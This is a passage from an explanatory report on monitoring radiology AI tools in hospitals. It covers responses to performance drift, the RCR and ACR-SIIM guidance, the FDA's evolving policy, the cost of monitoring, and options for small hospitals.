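Restriction fits this case. The department can stop sending X-rays from the portable machine to the software and mark those X-rays "not analysed" on the worklist. If the department suspended triage software altogether, it would also have to tell the radiographers, who may be relying on the software to alert the radiologist.

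If a vendor's update caused the problem, the quickest remedy may be to return to the previous version. In the United States, a manufacturer can get advance approval for certain planned changes. According to a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), FDA guidance from August 2025 says the manufacturer's update procedures should include real-world monitoring, including its triggers and frequency, and plans for rolling a change back.

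The hospital should notify the vendor even if no rule makes it file an incident report. It should send the software version, the scanner details and examples of the fault, and ask whether other customers have reported the same problem. The Royal College of Radiologists advises departments assessing a supplier to ask whether it collects incidents from all its sites and passes them on. The College also keeps a registry of AI tools in British hospitals, which a department can use to find others with the same product and warn them directly.

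The last step is to check that the fix worked. The department needs to test the corrected software on new cases as well as the seven missed ones, because a vendor can adjust a model until it gets seven known cases right without fixing the general fault. In the next 300 X-rays, the department should expect about nine disagreements if the rate is back to 3%, and about 24 if it is still 8%.

That comparison can make a useless fix look effective. If the alarm was due to chance, disagreement would have returned to 3% whatever the hospital did. Similarly, the screening site could have lowered its recall rate just by raising the threshold far enough. The evidence that the new threshold was safe is that the AI still detected cancers, both those found at screening and those that doctors diagnosed between rounds.

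Whoever reported the problem should hear what happened, because people who never get an answer tend to stop reporting. At Mayo, the person who files a ticket receives a message when staff have resolved it.

### British and American guidance

The Royal College of Radiologists' monitoring guidance, published in March 2026, has four steps: make an inventory, decide what to monitor, collect the data, and act on problems. Monitoring should cover people (whether staff use the AI as intended), process (whether the AI handles all the right scans promptly) and product (whether the AI is accurate). The college leaves audit frequency, sample sizes and alarm thresholds to each department.

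Two months later, the American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine issued the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It puts a governance group in charge rather than one person. The group should include at least one physician qualified to use the AI, and the person who proposes a new tool should not be a member. Before deployment, the practice tests the tool on local data against targets it has already set, which gives it a baseline for detecting drift.

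The American document covers more kinds of AI, including generative tools and software that the FDA doesn't regulate, whereas the British guidance leaves out language models. It also sets higher expectations for vendors, who should warn customers before installing a new version and are encouraged to give the reason when software rejects a scan. But it gives much less guidance on what to do when performance falls. It calls for "a monitoring mechanism" without specifying a frequency, a threshold or a procedure for investigating.

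Both documents connect AI monitoring with meetings where radiologists learn from mistakes. The American document asks practices to review "complications or adverse events potentially related to AI use". That leaves out most AI misreads, because a misread that a radiologist corrects is neither a complication nor an adverse event. The British college asks departments to track disagreements and look for patterns in the errors, which would include corrected misreads.

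The American practice parameter advises against permanently storing AI outputs that a physician hasn't incorporated into the usual reporting process. This probably refers to the patient's record, since the same document tells practices to keep monitoring data. Read literally, though, it would discourage hospitals from keeping the wrong results that their radiologists rejected, which could make monitoring harder. Hospitals can follow both recommendations by storing rejected results in a log separate from the patient's record.

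Neither document is binding, and the American one states that it doesn't set a legal standard of care. According to AHRA, an association of imaging managers, the ACR's recognition programme for hospitals that use AI relies on organisations to attest that they have governance, testing and monitoring in place. Formal accreditation might require more proof. AuntMinnie's *SIIM* reports that the ACR's council is expected to approve an accreditation programme in spring 2027.

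### The FDA's position

The FDA expects manufacturers to do most of the monitoring, but much of its policy is unfinished, including its main document, a January 2025 draft on managing AI devices throughout their lifetime. The draft warns that performance may "change or degrade over time" and says manufacturers should generally have a monitoring plan, according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. MedTech Dive reported that Michelle Tarver, director of the FDA's device centre, has said it plans to issue a final version. An earlier FDA list of priorities put that version on its B-list.

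It was apparently still a draft in early October 2026, when the agency published its priorities for fiscal year 2027. Those priorities include AI guidance (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

The FDA has also asked the public how to measure AI performance in real use. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* lists the topics, which include metrics, data sources and the role of human expert review. Asking such basic questions suggests that the agency had not settled on answers.

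In August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which includes several possible ways to match monitoring to risk. The paper is neither a policy nor a draft policy, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). It has drawn more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

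The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a medical device before it goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This would bring useful devices to patients sooner, but it would work only if the monitoring caught errors that the earlier tests missed. Most of the evidence about errors is in hospitals, so a manufacturer can't count misreads that hospitals don't record.

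### Cost and small hospitals

Neither college gives a cost for monitoring, but the time needed for one tool can be roughly estimated. A ten-minute check of the counts every week takes about nine hours a year. Reviewing three alarms with ten cases each, at ten minutes a case, takes five hours. A blind reading of 500 agreements, at three minutes each, takes 25 hours. The total is about 39 hours, not including time spent connecting the systems or fixing faults.

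For ten tools, that is about 390 hours a year, almost two-thirds of it spent on blind readings. If the hospital did blind readings only for its three riskiest tools, the total would fall to about 210 hours. This saving is the best argument for monitoring in proportion to risk, which the Royal College of Radiologists recommends so that monitoring doesn't use up the time that AI saves. Automatic counts take little enough time to run for every tool, but the hospital should reserve expert readings for the tools whose unnoticed errors would do the most harm.

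A hospital can judge that risk by asking how serious a miss would be, how many patients the tool affects, and whether anyone checks the scan independently. Software that clears X-rays without a radiologist needs the most attention, while an image-processing tool whose faults are obvious on the screen needs much less. This ranking can be wrong, because a measurement tool may seem low-risk until an update changes follow-up for one patient in five. Hospitals should therefore check even low-risk tools more closely for a few weeks after any change to the AI or the scanners.

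Mayo is a poor guide to what an ordinary hospital can do. It builds its own algorithms, and the paper by Cook and colleagues has 24 authors. AHRQ says some hospitals have teams for clinical AI while others are only starting to explore it. In Britain, some NHS trusts still lack software to compare AI results with reports automatically. The Royal College of Radiologists says a targeted manual review can provide "equivalent assurance on a smaller scale".

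A small audit can easily miss a rise in the disagreement rate. Suppose a hospital reviews 50 X-rays by hand and investigates if it finds four or more disagreements. If the disagreement rate has risen from 3% to 8%, the hospital will still find three or fewer 43% of the time, and so won't investigate. A manual audit is much better than nothing, but it protects a small hospital less well than a continuous chart protects a large one.

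Small hospitals can get more protection by sharing the work. A regional network could run the charts for all its members and employ one person to investigate alarms, and members could pool their expert readings. Vendors can supply counts of runs, failures and flags, which the Royal College of Radiologists already tells departments to request. A hospital should still check a few of these counts against its own records, because the vendor's counts omit any scan that never reached its server.

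If a hospital can't manage even this for a high-risk tool, it should reconsider using the tool. The benefit of a triage product that saves a few minutes per scan may not justify the risk of unmonitored errors. The decision is harder for a hospital with no radiologist on site at night, because even imperfect software may find bleeds that would otherwise wait until morning. Because that hospital has the strongest reason to use the AI but the fewest people to check it, it should get priority for a shared monitoring service.
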